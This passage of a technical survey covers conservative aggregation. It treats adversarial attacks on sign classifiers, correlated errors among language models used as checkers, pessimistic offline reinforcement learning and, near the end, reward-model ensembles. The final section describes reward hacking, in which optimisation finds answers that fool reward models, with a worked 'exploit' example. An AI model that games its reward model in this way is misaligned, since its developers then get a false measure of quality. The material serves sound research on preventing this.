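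Both attacks change the pixels slightly to make a network misread the image. The weaker one takes a single step, while the stronger one takes ten smaller steps and adjusts its direction each time. The single models stayed fairly accurate under the weaker attack, which barely affected most of the combined systems. Under the stronger attack, every system misread more than a third of the signs. The soft methods still prevented many of the severe errors, but they couldn't identify a sign correctly when the attack had made most of the models misread it.

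The majority vote made 338 severe errors under the stronger attack, about five times as many as the soft vote, although the two were almost equally accurate. This is probably because the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest of the three models, when all three gave different answers. Total disagreement is a clear warning that something is wrong, so a car could instead keep its current speed and wait for another sign.

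The weighted vote in effect follows the most trusted source. In the earlier run, EfficientNetB0 had 57% of the total weight, enough to outvote the other two models together, and in the table its results on the original images match those of the weighted vote exactly. Under the stronger attack, though, it made 118 severe errors alone and the weighted vote made only 62, so the two tests probably used different attack images. Gao and colleagues don't specify which model the images for the combined system were meant to fool. If it was AlexNet, their baseline, an attacker who targeted all three models could do more damage than the table shows.

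The severity rating is the same for a 60 sign read as 120 and a 120 sign read as 60. That fits the earlier motorway example, in which slowing down sharply was also a hazard. But the counts of severe errors therefore combine readings that were too high with readings that were too low, so they don't show how well the minimum rule would have worked.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

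A software agent might ask several language models whether an action is safe, hoping that one will notice what the others miss. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. In the smaller collection, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the larger one, where most questions had more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Some of this excess arises because certain wrong answers are tempting enough to mislead even models with nothing in common.

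More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain are harder for another good model to catch. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading weaker models gave them too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A guardian that checks another system's plan could fail in the same way.

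Newer models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

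The 15 models scored about 75% on average, and their majority vote did much better than a model picked at random. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, but that is true only for someone who already knows which model is best. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 98%. A few of the shared failures came from flawed questions. Some asked about a document that the models hadn't received, and one had a misprint in its answer options.

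### A lone correct answer

Conservative aggregation doesn't need a majority, because it selects the most cautious answer. It can therefore use a lone correct answer to narrow the gap between 0.843 and 98.4% only if that answer is also the most cautious, and most questions about Colombian law have no cautious answer.

Suppose the database agent uses 15 models to check whether a database is live, and they are wrong as often, both individually and all at once, as they were on the legal questions. The agent stops if any model classifies the database as live. It would miss a live database only if all 15 models were wrong, which happened on 1.6% of the legal questions. The best single model would miss 9.5% of live databases.

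When the database is only a staging copy, the agent can safely proceed, but a single wrong model is enough to stop it. The 15 models were all correct on only 31% of the legal questions, and at that rate the agent would stop needlessly 69% of the time. Users would probably start approving its requests without reading them.

Requiring more votes would reduce needless stops but quickly weaken the protection. On 27 of the 305 legal questions, no more than three models were right. An agent that stopped only when four models classified a database as live would therefore miss 8.9% of live databases, only slightly fewer than the best model alone would miss. The earlier advice to require two votes out of five worked well because it assumed independent channels. When errors are shared, the extra votes a designer requires to avoid false alarms may be missing when a hazard is real.

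### When every estimate is off in the same direction

Errors in numerical estimates can cancel out when some are above the truth and others below it. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 with 15 models and 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate. They collected about 2.5 million answers and measured errors in orders of magnitude.

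They split each error into parts:

error = μ + cⱼ + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, cⱼ is the additional error shared by all its answers to question j, and u is the remaining variation from one answer to the next. For a typical model, cⱼ accounted for about 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

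A rule for combining estimates can't remove a shared error if its output shifts by the same amount as its inputs. An error that raises every estimate by 20 also raises their mean, median and minimum by 20. Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams made up of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

The direction of the errors makes the minimum rule less reliable in some uses. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, with the crossover at around two million. If an agent needs to estimate a small quantity for which a lower value is safer, such as the weight in kilograms that a shelf can hold, its estimates will tend to be too high together, and even the lowest may be too high.

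Three rounds of debate between the models made the shared error harder to notice, because debate reduced the spread of the estimates by 93% but left the error unchanged. An agent that took the minimum after such a debate would lose most of its margin of caution without becoming more accurate, so it should collect the separate estimates before the models debate. The models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested were fairly small. The strongest current models may well make smaller errors, but nothing suggests that debate would make those errors independent.

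### The shrinking margin of the minimum

For three independent readings, the minimum's average margin below the truth was 0.85 standard deviations. It shrinks when the readings share errors.

Suppose that each reading has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two readings have the same correlation r. Reading i can then be written as

xᵢ = truth + σ(√r · U + √(1 − r) · zᵢ).

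U is an error that all the readings share, and each zᵢ is an error specific to one reading. U and the zᵢ are all independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses the same construction for language models that answer yes-or-no questions.

Because U raises or lowers all the readings equally, it has no effect on which one is lowest:

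minimum = truth + σ√r · U + σ√(1 − r) · (lowest zᵢ).

Because the shared error U averages zero, the minimum is below the truth on average by √(1 − r) times the margin for the same number of independent readings. This factor doesn't depend on the number of readings. For three readings, the chance that all are too high is 1/8 + (3/4π) · arcsin r, with the angle in radians.

| Correlation r | Average margin of the lowest of three | Chance that the lowest is too high |
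|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85σ | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ | 25% |
| 0.75 | 0.42σ | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.27σ | 39% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

A correlation of 0.75 between the errors halves the margin. For the car whose readings have a standard deviation of 4 km/h, the minimum of three readings is on average 1.7 km/h below the limit, compared with 3.4 km/h when the errors are independent. The car holds up the traffic behind it less, but it now exceeds the limit about one time in three.

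A designer can't detect this from the readings alone. The gap between the lowest and highest readings shrinks by the same factor, so at a correlation of 0.75 it is half as wide as it would be for independent readings. A designer who judged the sensors' accuracy by how closely they agree would think they were twice as accurate as they are. The designer has to compare the readings with known speed limits to measure the actual errors.

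Under the same model, Turkmen and colleagues prove that if all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated, adding more of them cannot reduce the overall error rate below a certain floor. For models that are right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.55 between their underlying errors, the floor is about 4%. A one-out-of-n rule can still reduce the miss rate below that floor, but it causes more false alarms.

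### Choosing signals that differ

The best evidence so far suggests that different inputs, such as another viewpoint or another kind of sensor, reduce shared errors most, followed by separate training data. Small changes to a network achieve little. Networks can also be trained to fail on different examples, but this can greatly reduce their accuracy. When Gottschalk and colleagues penalised shared errors strongly enough to bring the correlation below 0.3, average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%. A milder penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

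Models that answer questions about images tend to share more errors when they belong to the same family, meaning they have the same architecture and much of the same training. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared 17 such models from eight families. On the main benchmark, the correlation between models' results averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

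Five of the models came from the same family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the weighted vote was wrong, which Bugaud attributes to errors that related models share. Combining each family's answers into one before the final vote recovered about a quarter of these questions. But it also gave weak families more influence and made the vote wrong on some easy questions, which nearly cancelled the gains. Giving more weight to accurate families produced a net gain of about half a percentage point.

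The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same company share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about 7 percentage points in the larger collection and 2 in the smaller one. Manrique and colleagues report that models group by ability rather than by company, but they counted all matching answers, including correct ones, so strong models will look similar even if their errors have nothing in common.

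Turkmen and colleagues show how to choose varied models without including bad ones. Their method repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most new information about the correct answer. On medical questions, five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the best result from choosing the most accurate models. A method that only avoided redundancy picked much weaker models early on, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. The improvement is small, but it takes no extra resources to run.

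### Measuring overlap before deployment

The most direct test is still to count joint failures on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson did with programs and Nagao and Machida did with object detectors. For conservative aggregation, a designer should also count errors in each direction separately. If two speed readings are often wrong together but one of them is always too low, the only harm under the minimum rule is that the car drives too slowly.

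Some causes of shared errors are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. Possenti and colleagues have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to recorded camera, lidar and radar data, each at four levels of severity. A designer could use it to degrade the camera and lidar data together, as fog would. The designer could then check whether the radar alone still triggers the cautious action, though this method can only test for causes that someone has thought of.

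Shared errors between language models may be predictable without labelled questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They compressed two models' answers separately, then as one joined text. If the joined text compresses much better than the separate texts, the answers share patterns. To remove similarities that come only from using the same characters equally often, they repeated the comparison with the bytes shuffled.

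Tieman and Markou then measured shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for how often the other models chose each question's wrong answers. The 20% of model pairs with the most distinct writing patterns had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Similarity in the meaning of the answers barely predicted this agreement. The link with writing patterns held on all ten benchmarks but was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning. Comparing writing patterns is a plausible way to shortlist models, but a designer would still need to test them together.

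Proving that two signals are nearly independent is much harder than detecting a high correlation between their failures. As with Weast's two sensing systems, testing the signals separately is enough only if they share hardly any failures. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. A pair that may fail together at most once in a million cases would need roughly three million examples. By contrast, if two signals each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, a test on 5,000 inputs would produce about 25 joint failures, while independent signals would be expected to produce at most one.

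## Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Most of the signals discussed so far were readings of a fact, such as a speed limit. An agent can also have several estimates of how well an action will turn out. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have used both proofs and experiments to study what happens when the agent acts on the lowest estimate.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. At each step it is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. An online agent learns these values by trying actions, while an offline agent has only a fixed set of records, such as hospital files or logs of human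 driving, and can't try actions before deployment.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A reward-maximizing agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, just as the lowest of several readings tends to be too low. An online agent soon corrects such an error because it takes the action and receives less reward than it predicted. An offline agent can't correct it this way because it learns only from data that has already been collected.

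The problem is worst for actions that appear rarely in the data. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. If the data contain the first action 480 times and 20 others once each, the chance that at least one of those 20 gave a reward of 1 is 99.7%. An agent that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data will then almost certainly choose one with an expected reward of 0.25 over one with 0.5, although 96% of its data came from the better action.

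Such errors also spread. Many methods estimate an action's value from the reward r and the estimated value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and the discount γ is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and the estimate for one action is 10 points too high, the error can add 9.9 points to the step before it and still about 6 points fifty steps earlier. The agent may therefore steer towards a distant state because of a single lucky record.

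### Pessimism about values and caution about facts

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism means using a low estimate of an action's value when the data leave that value uncertain. This can lead an agent to do the opposite of what it would do if it were being cautious about a fact.

On the motorway, the minimum rule made the car slow to 30 because that was the lowest reading of the limit. A pessimistic agent would instead lower its value estimates for actions that its data covered poorly. Drivers rarely slow to 30 on an open motorway, so an agent trained on their logs would have little data on the consequences and would probably keep going at 108, which is the better choice here. But if the logs came from drivers who habitually sped through roadworks, a pessimistic agent would tend to speed too. Pessimism favours familiar actions, which are safe only if the people who produced the data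 mostly acted safely and the rewards account for the harm.

The safeguard assumes that readings can be ordered by caution. This is easier with value estimates than with sensors, because all value estimates are on one scale and a lower value always means a worse expected outcome. However, lowering every action's estimate by the same amount doesn't change which action the agent picks, so pessimism matters only when some estimates are less certain than others. Braking or stopping gets no special treatment.

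### Two actions, three estimates each

Suppose an agent has three estimates for each of two actions, one common in the data and one rare.

| Action | Estimates | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | 9.8, 10.0, 10.1 | 9.97 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.84 |
| Rarely seen | 6, 11.5, 14 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 6 | 7.16 |

An agent that ranks the actions by mean or median chooses the rare one. If it ranks them by the minimum or the lower confidence bound (the estimate minus a multiple of its uncertainty), it chooses the well-covered one. A small penalty is enough to change the choice, since the agent switches once it subtracts more than about 0.17 standard deviations.

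With only these two actions, choosing the rare one is reasonable if its three estimates are right on average, because it is then worth about half a point more. The case for pessimism becomes strong when the agent can choose among many rare actions. Suppose there are 100 of them, each actually worth 8, and the average of the three estimates for each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.3. The highest of those averages will be around 13.8, above the well-covered action's 10, so the agent will choose that rare action and lose two points.

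### From two estimates to five hundred

One remedy dates from online learning. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, trained two neural networks to estimate values and used the smaller estimate whenever they updated either one:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)).

Taking the smaller of two value estimates causes the underestimation described earlier, which *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies as a drawback. In offline learning, however, some underestimation is useful as long as it mainly affects actions the agent knows little about.

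An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, extended the idea from two networks to N and called the method SAC-N, after the learning algorithm Soft Actor-Critic. Leaving out a term that encourages varied behaviour, its target is

r + γ · min(Q₁(s′, a′), …, Q_N(s′, a′)).

The networks agree closely on actions in the data, because training pulls all of them towards the same numbers there. They differ more on unfamiliar actions, so the minimum lowers those values more. If the estimates for an action follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

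m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) · σ,

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Taking the minimum is therefore much like subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, and the number of networks sets the multiple. The multiple grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten networks to 3.04 for five hundred, so fifty times as many networks only double the penalty.

On one task, a simulated one-legged hopper, SAC-N needed 500 networks to learn stably. An and colleagues traced this to the networks being too similar. Near the data, the networks tended to agree on both an action's value and how that value would change if the action changed slightly. As a result, their errors were correlated for some unfamiliar actions, and taking the minimum of their similar estimates hardly penalised those actions.

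The improved method, Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), adds a training term that makes the networks' gradients less similar. A network's gradient is the direction in which changing the action would raise its estimate most, and the term penalizes each pair of networks according to how closely their gradients align. EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the hopper tasks. Because the training term, rather than missing data, causes some of the networks' disagreement, the size of that disagreement is hard to interpret as a measure of what the agent doesn't know.

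A designer can also subtract the penalty directly and value each action at

mean − β · standard deviation.

This separates the amount of pessimism from the number of networks. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) used penalties of 4 and 8 standard deviations with at most 64 networks. By the formula above, taking the minimum would require roughly 19,000 networks to apply a penalty of 4 standard deviations.

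### Conservative Q-Learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, achieved pessimism without an ensemble. Their method, CQL, trains the value estimates to minimise

α · (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the actions in the data) + ½ · (prediction error)².

The first part lowers the values of actions that the current policy is likely to take and raises the values of actions in the data. The two effects cancel where the policy behaves like the data, but the lowering dominates where the policy is likely to take actions that are rare in the data. α sets the strength of this lowering.

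According to the theory, the resulting reduction in the policy's estimated value for a single decision is α times the average of π/π_data − 1 over the actions the policy takes. Here π is the probability that the policy gives an action, and π_data is that action's probability in the data. Suppose drivers in the data braked 90% of the time and swerved 10%. The reduction is α(1/0.1 − 1), or 9α, for a policy that always swerves, and α(1/0.9 − 1), or about 0.11α, for one that always brakes.

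Kumar and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. The required α falls as the amount of data grows. The guarantee covers the policy's average value, so estimates for individual actions can still be too high, especially for actions common in the data. A simpler version without the upward push keeps every action's estimate low. In the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) judged that a purely downward penalty tends to underestimate values too much.

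### Benchmark results from 2021

An and colleagues compared these methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert trained online gets 100. The second column shows the average score across 18 datasets for a running cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker. The third column shows the score on one hopper dataset, recorded from a policy about a third as good as the expert.

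| Method | Average of 18 datasets | Hopper, mediocre data |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded behaviour | 49.9 | 54.1 |
| Smaller of two networks | 16.2 | 0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 |
| EDAC | 85.2 | 101.6 |

Taking the smaller of two estimates, which adds only a little pessimism, was nearly useless on most of these tasks and did much worse than copying the data. With enough pessimism, an agent trained only on mediocre recordings of a hopper moved about as well as the expert. But extra pessimism had little to correct when the data included everything a cheetah agent recorded while training to expert level, from early failures to good runs. On that data, taking the smaller of two estimates scored 86.8 and SAC-N scored 84.5.

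SAC-N also did poorly at manipulating a pen with a robot hand, a task with only 25 human demonstrations to learn from. It scored 9.5, against 25.8 for copying and 52.1 for EDAC. Its success on the hopper doesn't seem easy to reproduce. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) lists published results from a later reimplementation, in which SAC-N scored 40.8 on the same mediocre hopper data.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but EDAC still has the highest average, 92.9, in Upadhyay's June 2026 comparison, which covers nine of the datasets. ReBRAC, a carefully tuned method from 2023 that needs only two value networks, follows with 89.7, while SAC-N has 83.5 and CQL 78.3.

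### What the theorems guarantee

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) gives the most general guarantee. Its method works backwards from the last step of a task. At each step h, it estimates the value of every action and subtracts an uncertainty bound Γ_h(s, a). The theorem's main condition is that, with a chosen high probability, the estimated result of every update is within Γ_h(s, a) of the true result for every state and action.

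The reason this works is easiest to follow for a single decision. Let est(a) be the estimated value of an action and a* the best action. The agent picks the action â with the highest est(a) − Γ(a). Then

true(â) ≥ est(â) − Γ(â) ≥ est(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ true(a*) − 2Γ(a*).

The first and last steps hold because the bound covers the error, and the middle step holds because the agent preferred â. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*) compared with the best action. Without the penalty, the same argument only limits the loss to Γ(a*) + Γ(â), which is much weaker because an agent that chooses the highest estimate tends to pick an action with a large error. Jin and colleagues call this link between the choice and the error a "spurious correlation", and pessimism removes it from the guarantee.

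For a task with many steps, the corresponding limit is

loss ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

which is twice the total uncertainty that the best policy would meet on its way. Uncertainty elsewhere doesn't count, so the data may be useless about a thousand bad actions as long as they cover the good ones.

The guarantee is relative to the best possible policy, so it doesn't ensure that the agent will be safe or even competent. Suppose the uncertainty bound is 0.3 for the well-covered action in the earlier example and 5 for the rare one. The theorem then limits the loss to 0.6 if the well-covered action is best, but only to 10 if the rare action is best, which guarantees very little.

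The condition on the bound is also hard to meet. Jin and colleagues construct a suitable bound for environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. They don't show that the spread of an ensemble of neural networks meets the condition, and it can easily fail to do so. If something in the training misled all three networks alike and the well-covered action's true value were 8, the spread would have to be multiplied by about 16 to cover the error. The theorem also assumes that the data come from the environment the agent will face. Logs from dry roads violate this assumption for a car on ice, and so do records whose rewards come from a faulty reward model.

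Rashidinejad and colleagues express the guarantee in terms of how often the best action appears in the data. For a single decision, let C be 1 divided by that action's share, so C is 10 if the share is 10%. With N records, the expected loss of the lower-confidence-bound rule is at most of the order of

√(C · log(2N|A|) / N),

where |A| is the number of actions. Ignoring the logarithm, four times as much data halves the loss. The same limit applies when the comparison is with any other action that the data cover well. A pessimistic agent should therefore do almost as well as the best well-covered option, even if the overall best one is missing from the data.

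Their rule subtracts √(log(2|A|/δ) / 2n) from the average reward of an action seen n times, where δ is the accepted chance of error. In the example with 500 records and 21 actions, setting δ to 1/500 gives a penalty of 0.10 for the common action and 2.23 for each of the others. The rule selects the common action, which scores 0.40, while the next-best action scores −1.23. A rare action would have to earn a reward of 1 on each of about 14 trials before the rule selected it.

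### Where pessimism has no advantage

If the best action makes up more than half of the data, choosing the most common action has a far better guarantee than the pessimistic rule. At a share of 80% with 100 records, Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula limits its expected loss to about 2 in 10 billion, while the limit for the pessimistic rule falls only with the square root of the number of records. This method fails completely once the best action's share drops below half. They proved that no single setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic rule optimal both above and below a share of half. This conflict disappears when there are two or more situations to learn about, and the pessimistic rule is then close to optimal across the whole range.

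Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) raised a more basic objection in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*. They proved that, for single decisions, three rules have nearly the same worst-case guarantee: a pessimistic rule, a neutral rule that picks the action with the highest average, and an optimistic rule that adds a bonus for uncertainty. Each guarantee is limited by the action with the fewest records. They also proved that no rule is best in every environment, because any rule that does as well as possible in one will do arbitrarily worse than necessary in another.

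The pessimistic rule does well if at least one good action is common in the data. The optimistic rule does well if all the bad actions are common, since any action that remains uncertain must then be good. For example, if a clinic gave each of five ineffective drugs to hundreds of patients and a sixth, effective drug to only three, a pessimistic agent learning from its records would keep prescribing one of the five.

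The optimistic rule needs a more unusual dataset. If m of k actions, chosen at random, are well covered, the pessimistic rule has the better performance limit with a probability of at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This is only 50% if one of two actions is covered, but 99.6% if five of ten are. Real coverage isn't random, and in many applications this probably favours pessimism further, since the data records people such as doctors and drivers, who mostly do things that work. Records of random trials, or of people doing the job badly, don't have this tendency.

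Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism is optimal when a rule's loss is judged relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the data. This standard allows larger losses when the best action is rare in the data. That is sensible for a hospital that can't experiment, but the proofs don't establish that a designer should choose this standard.

### When shared targets turn pessimism into optimism

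SAC-N and EDAC train all their networks towards the same pessimistic target. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that this can have the reverse of the intended effect. They compared two ways of training an ensemble:

- Shared targets: every network learns r + γ · (mean − standard deviation), computed over all the networks.
- Independent targets: network i learns r + γ · Qᵢ(s′, a′) from its own estimate alone.

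With independent targets, the agent becomes pessimistic only when it chooses an action, by taking the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The difference matters because a neural network generalises, so changing its target for one action also shifts its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the estimates for actions A and B have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, and raising B's target by 1 lowers A's estimate by 0.5. With shared targets, the penalty lowers B's target by 1, which raises A's estimate by 0.5. After A's own penalty of 0.2, its value is still 0.3 higher than without pessimism. With independent targets, each network's error in B carries over to its estimate for A. If the two errors are unrelated, A's standard deviation becomes √(0.2² + 0.5²), or 0.54, and the agent subtracts it. A standard deviation can't be negative, so subtracting it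 never raises A's value.

Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the result for infinitely wide networks and then looked for it in simple simulated problems with linear models. In 221 of 1,000 runs, shared targets produced a bonus for at least one action.

MSG, an algorithm that uses the method with independent targets, was tested on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", must cross. The data contain runs along arbitrary paths, and the agent receives a reward only at the goal, so it has to join pieces of different runs into a route. The table includes IQL, a method that learns values only from actions in the data.

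| Maze and data | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, "play" | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Ensembles with shared targets failed completely in the medium and large mazes, whether they used the minimum or the lower confidence bound. The code for the three versions differed by only two lines. The minimum with shared targets matched MSG on the cheetah, hopper and walker when both had four networks. With 64 networks, the minimum's scores dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's stayed stable. An and colleagues had good results with much larger ensembles on similar tasks, but they chose the number of networks separately for each dataset.

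Even with independent targets, the networks' errors aren't independent, because all the networks learn from the same records. Ghasemipour and colleagues found a related limit when the data came only from experts. An ensemble trained without examples of bad actions can't predict that an unfamiliar action will be bad, so MSG needed an additional penalty like the one in CQL.

They also tried ensembles that use less compute because their members share most of one network. These were competitive on the simpler tasks but failed with most settings in the mazes.

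### Too much pessimism

A pessimistic agent passes up good actions when it has little data about them. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, describes the resulting policy as one that avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. Nobody observes the reward the agent would have earned, so this error goes undetected, unlike a false alarm on the road.

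Pessimism can also keep an agent close to bad data. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained CQL on mixtures of expert and random behaviour for the walker and the cheetah. CQL's scores fell as the share of random behaviour rose. Its penalty pulls the policy towards behaviour that is common in the data, and more of that behaviour was random in these mixtures. Some decline would be expected anyway if more random data left fewer expert examples to learn from.

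Measuring uncertainty more accurately can reduce the value lost to pessimism. A simple penalty depends only on how often an action appears in the data, so it must be large enough to cover outcomes that vary as widely as possible. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, a review from January 2025, calls this overly pessimistic and recommends penalties based on the variance in the data. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and the total reward after a given action has a standard deviation of 5. With 10,000 records of that action, and ignoring constants and smaller terms, the count-based penalty is about 100/√10,000, or 1, while the variance-based penalty is about 5/√10,000, or 0.05. With the smaller penalty, the agent gives up far less value and the guarantee still holds.

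For neural networks, designers usually set the amount of pessimism by trial and error. SAC-N needs a suitable, often large, number of networks, and *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is one attempt to solve this problem. UNIQ, which Upadhyay published in June 2026, is meant to adjust pessimism automatically to how well the data cover each state.

UNIQ builds on IQL, which values a state by an expectile of the outcomes in the data. An expectile is a kind of average. At 0.5 it is the ordinary mean, and closer to 1 it gives more weight to the best outcomes. IQL uses the same level everywhere, while UNIQ varies the level τ from state to state:

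τ(s) = τ_min + (τ_max − τ_min) / (1 + e^(5(u(s) − 1))).

Here u(s) is the disagreement among three networks, divided by the 90th percentile of the ensemble's prediction errors on held-out records. With limits of 0.5 and 0.9, τ is about 0.9 where the networks agree, 0.7 where u is 1, and 0.5 where u is 2. UNIQ also subtracts κ standard deviations when it computes training targets.

UNIQ averaged 85.2 on the nine datasets, against 81.6 for IQL, and scored higher than IQL on each. It scored well below EDAC and ReBRAC, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs a tenth of EDAC's memory.

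Upadhyay tested the same κ on several tasks, which gives the most useful result for judging pessimism. The "replay" data are more varied than the other two datasets because they contain everything an agent recorded until it reached mediocre performance.

| κ | Hopper, mediocre data | Hopper, replay data | Walker, mediocre data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
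| 1 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

A penalty of one standard deviation gave the best result on the first dataset but a very poor one on the second, although both used the same robot. Each number comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the drop from 58.1 to 13.7 on the second dataset is too large to dismiss easily.

The evidence that UNIQ solves this problem is weaker. Upadhyay set κ separately for each task, at 0 or 0.5, so the adjustment was partly manual. In single-run tests on four datasets, varying τ by state brought no overall gain. With κ at 1, the average score was 48.0 with a varying τ and about 49 with a fixed one. A version with only one network, which can't measure disagreement, averaged 59.1, compared with 59.4 for the full method. The full method also scored 59.3 on the hopper's replay data in these tests but 101.6 in the main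 results, a gap much larger than its average lead over IQL.

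## Conservative scores under optimisation: ensembles of reward models

Offline methods take the recorded rewards as correct. Developers who want a language model to give helpful answers usually have no such record, so they train a second network, the reward model, to estimate how good an answer is. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the network learns a score r for each answer such that

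probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of two points, for example, means that people should prefer A 88% of the time.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. Developers usually subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, from the score for moving away from the original model.

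Both methods search for high scores, so they tend to favour overrated answers, as an offline agent does with overrated actions. Quality usually rises with the score at first. If the search continues, it finds more overrated answers, and quality falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking.

Optimisation automatically searches for outputs that fool a reward model, even if nobody intends harm. A road sign doesn't change in response to the camera that reads it, so the nearest parallel is McAfee's test, in which people looked for an alteration that would fool the camera.

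A rare shared error matters more when the system picks from many answers. Suppose three reward models each badly overrate 1% of answers, and all three share 5% of these errors. As in the earlier example with three channels, all three badly overrate roughly 1 answer in 2,000. But if the system picks from 12,500 answers, the chance that at least one is badly overrated by all three models is 99.8%. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.2%.

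### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three objectives for an ensemble of k reward models:

- Mean: (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- Worst case: min(R₁, …, R_k)
- Uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ · variance

The worst-case objective applies the minimum rule to rewards. In the third objective, λ sets how strongly disagreement between the reward models lowers the score. The table shows two hypothetical answers, one sound and one that exploits a weakness in four of the five reward models.

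| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.2 | 6 | 6.1 |
| Exploit | 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.7 |

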